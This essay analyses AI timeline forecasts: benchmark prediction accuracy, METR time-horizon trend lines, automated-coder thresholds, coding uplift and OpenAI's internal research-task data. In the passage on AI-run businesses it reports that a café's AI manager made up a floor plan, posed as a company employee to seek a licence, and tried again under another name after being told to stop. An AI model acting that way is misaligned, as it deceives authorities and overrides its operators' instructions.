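Across the five tests, the forecasters' intervals contained the result 81% of the time on average. They had broadly expected the 2025 test scores but not the revenue, partly because the starting value they saw for revenue was out of date. Cotra, who came third, was too high on nearly every test, unlike the median forecaster, but she underestimated revenue almost as badly as the median forecaster did, predicting $17 billion. People whose timelines depend on AI's economic value rather than its test scores therefore had more to learn from the 2025 results.

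The FrontierMath forecasts also changed while the survey was open, after OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before then gave a median forecast about 30% below the eventual score, while those who answered afterwards overreacted slightly, with a median about 10% above it.

How accurately people predicted scores on these tests doesn't show whose timeline is right. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They predicted the scores about as well as those who expected such machines later, and the small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. A forecaster can expect test scores to rise quickly and still have a long timeline because she doubts that the tests measure what matters.

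### The 2021 forecasts on MATH and MMLU

The best-known failure to expect progress dates from August 2021, when the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four tests. His group had created one of them, MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% by June 2022 and over 50% by 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they were so optimistic.

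Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the best MATH score in June 2022 was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, the result was 68%, while the forecasters had predicted 57.1%. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on a video test and somewhat slower on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate tampering. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the misses. Steinhardt had paid a highly rated team about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026, and the 2022 result was already at the 75th percentile of that forecast.

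Google's Minerva produced the MATH score, which Google published on the day the forecasts closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have looked too high, and people might now cite it as an example of hype.

Some forecasters learned quickly. Steinhardt registered his own predictions for June 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Metaculus did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. Steinhardt warns in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that his own success rests on two questions.

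Lifland had missed badly on both tests in 2021, and his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* (2022) describes how this changed his other forecasts. His median for transformative AI moved from about 2060 to about 2050, partly because of other arguments. His median for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad moved from 2047 to 2033. AI models reached that standard in 2025, so his new median was still eight years too late. He admitted that he based the size of his updates on how surprised he felt, and he thought very few people had a good enough model of AI progress to do better.

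### When repeated surprises show a missing trend

A forecaster who has fully accounted for a trend should find results above her median about half the time and outside her 80% intervals about one time in five. If results keep landing above her median, her forecast is missing part of the trend. Six independent results in a row above the median would happen by luck only one time in 64. A forecaster who sees such a pattern should raise her next forecast before the next release, because she can already predict which way that release would move it.

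The results are rarely independent, however. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's tests are correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying capability. If the errors on n tests have a correlation of r with one another, the tests are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, which is an invented figure, five tests are worth 1.3. Adding forecasters doesn't help either, since all 421 people in the survey were predicting the same six numbers.

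In 2021, results on three of the four tests were above the forecast. At least three would be above it by chance five times in 16, so the count alone is weak evidence. The size of the misses is much stronger evidence, but the largest miss depended on the date of a single paper.

A reader commenting on Lifland's retrospective took the opposite view, arguing that since all the forecasts had failed in the same direction, people should also expect human-level AI sooner. Lifland replied that a few data points shouldn't carry so much weight, and pointed to an earlier analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus. As Open Philanthropy (2023) summarises it, that analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. Lifland thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average question, but not by enough to outweigh the rest. In hindsight, the reader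 was closer to the truth about mathematics, but the forecasts for 2025 show that forecasters did not keep underestimating progress in every area.

More resolved forecasts would help, and Sarma and colleagues list their shortage among the field's main weaknesses. But Cotra's revised forecast of 100 hours may be impossible to check. The existing software tasks are already too short to measure the best models, and she doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure them through December.

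## How far along the trend line transformative AI lies

A forecaster must choose a threshold before a trend line can give a date, and forecasters' thresholds differ so widely that this choice can affect the date more than any single release. The table applies the crossing-date formula to Claude Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success in April 2026. The table counts a working year as 2,000 hours. All four threshold horizons come from published forecasts of when AI will automate software or research work.

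| Horizon required at 80% success | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Date if horizons double every four months | Date if they double every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 5.8 | March 2028 | August 2029 |
| One year | 9.3 | May 2029 | September 2031 |
| Three years | 10.9 | November 2029 | August 2032 |
| 125 years | 16.3 | September 2031 | October 2035 |

At the faster pace, the forecast date is three and a half years later with the highest threshold than with the lowest. A model that is a factor of two above or below the trend line moves the date by four months, and a model on the line does not change it.

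### Kokotajlo's lower threshold

Daniel Kokotajlo had thought that an automated coder, an AI that a company would choose over its human software engineers, would require an 80% horizon of three years. In spring 2026 he cut the requirement to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the *Q1 2026 timelines update*. That removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), which take a little over six months at his doubling time of four months.

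His median moved about a year and a half earlier in the same update, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so the threshold explains only part of the change. He and his colleagues also switched to the newer version of METR's measure and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, which would matter most if growth were simply exponential. Before Mythos Preview, the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, about 12 doublings short of three years, and shortening each doubling by a month and a half would bring the forecast forward by 18 months.

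In Kokotajlo's model, the doublings get faster as horizons grow. Steady four-month doublings would reach a one-year horizon in the second half of 2029, about a year after his median. Ryan Greenblatt gave one reason to expect faster doublings in an August 2025 post for Redwood Research. People use much the same skills on a project of a few years as on one of a few months, whereas the skills for a day's work are not enough for several months' work. An AI that had mastered projects of a few months might therefore progress quickly to much longer ones. Greenblatt gave a 10% to 15% chance that this effect would double the pace before AI could do month-long tasks reliably, and put Kokotajlo's figure at about 35%.

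In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Eli Lifland reported how the model's forecast changes with its settings. Kokotajlo's settings give June 2028. Switching to Lifland's doubling time of four and a half months moves the forecast to October 2028, and then raising the threshold from one year to Lifland's 125 years moves it to December 2029. That increase in the threshold requires seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a steady pace but take only 14 in the model. Kokotajlo's reduction of the threshold from three years to one therefore probably accounts for three to six months of his revision, or a sixth to a third of it.

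Lifland thinks he and Kokotajlo disagree about the threshold mainly because Kokotajlo accepts a lower success rate and assumes the necessary tasks are shorter. They also count the time differently when many people work on a task in parallel. A new score on METR's chart wouldn't settle these differences. The definition of an automated coder is also loose. One reader objected that no company will ever face the choice it describes, and that layoffs could range from ruinous to barely noticeable. The group accepted the criticism but had not found a better milestone.

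After Opus 4.6, Ajeya Cotra raised her forecast for time horizons but decided that long horizons implied less about automation than she had thought. Kokotajlo moved the other way, deciding that shorter horizons would be enough for automation. Both had reasonable arguments, but the model's time horizon could not show who was right.

By August, Kokotajlo's group had moved most of its weight away from time horizons. The AI Futures Project (2026) explained that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. A researcher at METR had noted that one setting in the group's model, for how quickly the doublings speed up, could move the date anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The group now relies mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals,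 so that

months to an automated coder = D × log₂((U\* − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

where U₀ is today's uplift, U\* is the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's medians are 2 for U₀, 20 for U\* and 5 for D, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. Replacing 20 with the full model's 32 adds less than four months, so the threshold matters much less here.

The uncertainty is now largely about the starting value for uplift. A METR study measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. The formula gives 33 months with a starting value of 1.2 and 13 months with a starting value of 4. Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured that time horizons, uplift and revenue all led him to nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence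 than it seems, because he chose the settings for all three, and the group admits that its existing views may have influenced such choices.

### Greenblatt's chain of gaps

Greenblatt's forecast has further stages after the time horizon reaches a month. The table lists the stages in his August 2025 post, with dates calculated by adding up his central estimates.

| Stage | His estimate | Resulting date |
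|---|---|---|
| 80% success on month-long tasks | four years away at 170 days per doubling; 25% chance by the start of 2028 | August 2029 |
| Full automation of research engineering | about two years later | August 2031 |
| Full automation of AI research and development | three months to a year and a half after that | late 2031 to early 2033 |

Adding medians is only approximate, but the result fits the 45% chance he gave to full automation by the start of 2033. He thought time horizons would mean little after the first stage, so METR's trend line can't track progress through the remaining stages, which take more than two years. Mythos Preview's time horizon of 3.1 hours implied that AI would reach month-long tasks in December 2028 at his pace of one doubling every 170 days, eight months earlier than in the table. That result doesn't measure the two gaps that follow.

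Those gaps also depend on how the earlier stages go. If AI could do month-long tasks before 2028, Greenblatt would expect research engineering to follow sooner. But if research engineering proved surprisingly easy to automate, he would expect a longer wait for the rest of AI research, because the harder work would remain.

His 15% chance of full automation by the start of 2029 can't come entirely from steady progress along this chain. He gave the first stage a 25% chance by the start of 2028 and thought it unlikely that the other two would follow within a year, so this route accounts for less than half of that 25%, or under 12.5 points. The rest has to come from other routes, such as a breakthrough or an even faster final year.

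OpenAI's staff have provided some evidence about the last gap. In September 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that researchers were using agents at more stages of their work, but still rarely for high-level planning. Two months later, OpenAI asked researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models had come from. Pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections from a small group,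 but they concern the kind of work that time horizons don't measure.

Wiblin says nobody knows how many of a researcher's abilities AI needs before it can improve itself without people. It might need the insight of a star researcher, or ordinary judgement might be enough because AI is fast and runs in many copies. Even full automation of AI research would not be transformative AI. In Lifland's comparison, superintelligence arrives 1.75 years after an automated coder if AI's research judgement improves at the rate he expects, or one year after at the rate Kokotajlo expects. Faster AI research could shorten all of these gaps, which is more plausible given METR's finding, described by Zvi, that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace.

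### Reliability and software tasks

Gary Marcus thinks the trend line records the wrong kind of progress, because it shows 50% success on software tasks. He writes that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do most things a person can do in 16 hours, such as watching a new two-hour film and discussing the plot sensibly. He guessed that Mythos Preview would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how many online jobs an AI can complete.

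How much the 50% success rate matters depends on who uses the results. One of Marcus's readers pointed out that a programmer who checks everything can keep the successes and throw away the failures. A company that sends the output straight to customers has no chance to remove the failures first.

The distance left on the trend line also depends on the required success rate. A METR researcher notes that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% success or more. Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. Extending METR's logistic curve through those two figures gives a horizon of about eight minutes at 98% success. Growing from eight minutes to 17.4 hours takes about seven doublings, so a forecaster who requires 98% success instead of 50% should add about 28 months at four months per doubling. The eight-minute figure is a rough extrapolation, since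 METR has too few tasks to measure success rates that high.

A different choice of human workers would also change the scale. METR times people who have never seen the code, and Wiblin thinks someone who works on it every day might need only a tenth of the time for some tasks. If that were true of all the tasks, horizons would be ten times shorter, and AI would reach any given horizon 13 months later at the same pace.

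METR's researcher describes other omissions that are harder to convert into months. The tasks are self-contained, while most month-long projects require people to work together. None involves ongoing interaction with a person, so a three-year horizon could mean either that the AI can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager or that it can do the whole job alone. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. People might have to step in half as often, but the remaining failures would probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

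In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes that the chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. Computers score all of METR's tasks, few of the tasks limit the resources a model can use, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. These differences are good reasons not to read a time horizon as the length of a job that AI can do. They don't show that progress on METR's tasks is unrelated to progress elsewhere. Showing that would require evidence from other kinds of work.

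### Messy work

Real tasks often have unclear goals. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that people sometimes don't know what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. It is harder to train AI for such messy work because developers can't automatically check thousands of attempts and reinforce the good ones. Wiblin calls AI's weakness at messy work perhaps his only major reason from 2026 to expect AGI later.

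Wiblin looks first at Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model gets $500 and tries to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. Models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later, while the designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. The models don't stop to work out how to maximise profit, although Wiblin thinks the best strategy is rather odd. Some newer models score lower because their training has made them less willing to use ruthless tactics.

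The AI-run café in Stockholm and shop in San Francisco test the same abilities with real money. Both lost money, but their mistakes are more informative than the losses, since many new businesses fail under human managers too. The café's AI manager sometimes failed to order food for the day. It made up a floor plan for an outdoor seating application and posed as an Andon Labs employee to seek an alcohol licence. After the company told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. The shop's manager was fairly good at daily operations but did almost no long-term planning.

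Scores on some broader tests of work have risen quickly. When OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025, the best models beat professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. However, the later graders were AI models, and GDPval consists of separate, well-specified tasks. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of work with thousands of disorganised files, Fable 5 met every requirement in only about 3% of tasks.

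Wiblin says AI has gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" at messy work, and that no existing evaluation can show whether it is improving faster or more slowly there than on clean tasks. Vending-Bench shows why this is hard to tell. The models' final balance grew tenfold in a year, or 3.3 doublings, while METR's time horizon doubles three times a year at its recent pace. By that measure, AI is improving at least as fast at messy work as on clean tasks. But the models' shortfall from a good human player fell only from $59,000 to $50,000. Nobody knows how to convert either change into hours of human work.

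### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Ramez Naam prefers data from real AI research, since that is the work AI would have to automate. OpenAI recorded how often its agents completed researchers' tasks without help and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. On tasks of under 15 minutes, the agents succeeded 86% of the time. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, was roughly 15 minutes from January to July 2026, with July similar to the whole period. He compares this with about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's scale, 16 times as long.

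In November Naam added newer data and found 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons he derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam thinks the gap between such estimates and real research is widening. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would delay any threshold by five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. A widening gap would delay distant thresholds by much more.

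His comparison partly depends on the rule of thumb that converts index scores into time horizons. For GPT-6 Astra, that rule gives 11 hours or 4.5 hours depending on which model it starts from, which changes the size of the gap by more than half. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also shows improvement on longer tasks, and its success rates are in the first two rows of the table. The horizons below them come from fitting METR's logistic curve to each month's two success rates, with task lengths set to 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints.

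| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, slightly slower than METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam's flat line and OpenAI's rapid improvement can therefore both be right. Agents became much better at long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones, so whether a forecaster sees a fast trend or almost none depends on the success rate she requires. The 80% figures are less certain because they are far shorter than the tasks used in the fit.

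According to Infobae, OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. Easier tasks would make progress look greater than it was, while harder tasks, given to agents because researchers trusted them more, would make it look smaller.

Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, 35% of those involving launching them, and 25% of those involving writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that their seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. Full automation requires AI to be good enough at even the kinds of work it does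 worst, so an average across all tasks could make full automation look closer than it is.

### Measuring whether the gap is closing

The unknown rate of progress on messy work can matter as much as the threshold. Naam's July figures for the time horizon at 80% success are four hours on METR's scale and 15 minutes on real research. A month-long horizon is 5.4 doublings from four hours and 9.4 from 15 minutes. If both horizons double every four months, they reach a month in spring 2028 on METR's scale and in late summer 2029 on real research. If the horizon on real research doubles only every eight months, it reaches a month in October 2032.

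To measure the difference, testers could give models two versions of the same projects, one with precise instructions and automatic scoring, and the other with vague goals, people to consult and expert judges. If they also timed people on both versions and repeated the test with several generations of models, they could compare the doubling times for the two versions at 50% and 80% success.

METR has begun to test more open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results for public models in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments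 less well than people did. These results show a weakness but no trend yet, and the score for designing evaluations would stay at zero until a model produced a useful one, even if the designs were improving.

Preliminary work by P-Zero Research is more favourable to AI. According to the AI Futures Project, it found that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research judgement on tasks with checkable answers. The models may therefore be weak mainly where nobody can check a judgement quickly, but the two results come from different sets of tasks, so comparing them can't establish that. Developers could test the idea by training a model only on checkable tasks and measuring how much it improves at the others. Wiblin suspects that they may already have unpublished results of this kind.

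OpenAI could remove the doubt about its own figures by testing each new model on the same sample of old research tasks. METR's researcher would also like detailed records, such as screen recordings, of how long people spend instructing agents, waiting for them, checking their work and writing code themselves. These would show how much human time AI saves on a task of a given length.

Surveys could track progress toward the automated coder more directly. OpenAI asked its researchers what share of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. This differs from Kokotajlo's milestone, which concerns a company's decision about its software engineers. But if OpenAI asked about software engineers and repeated the question with each new model, the answers would show how close the company was to preferring AI to all of them.
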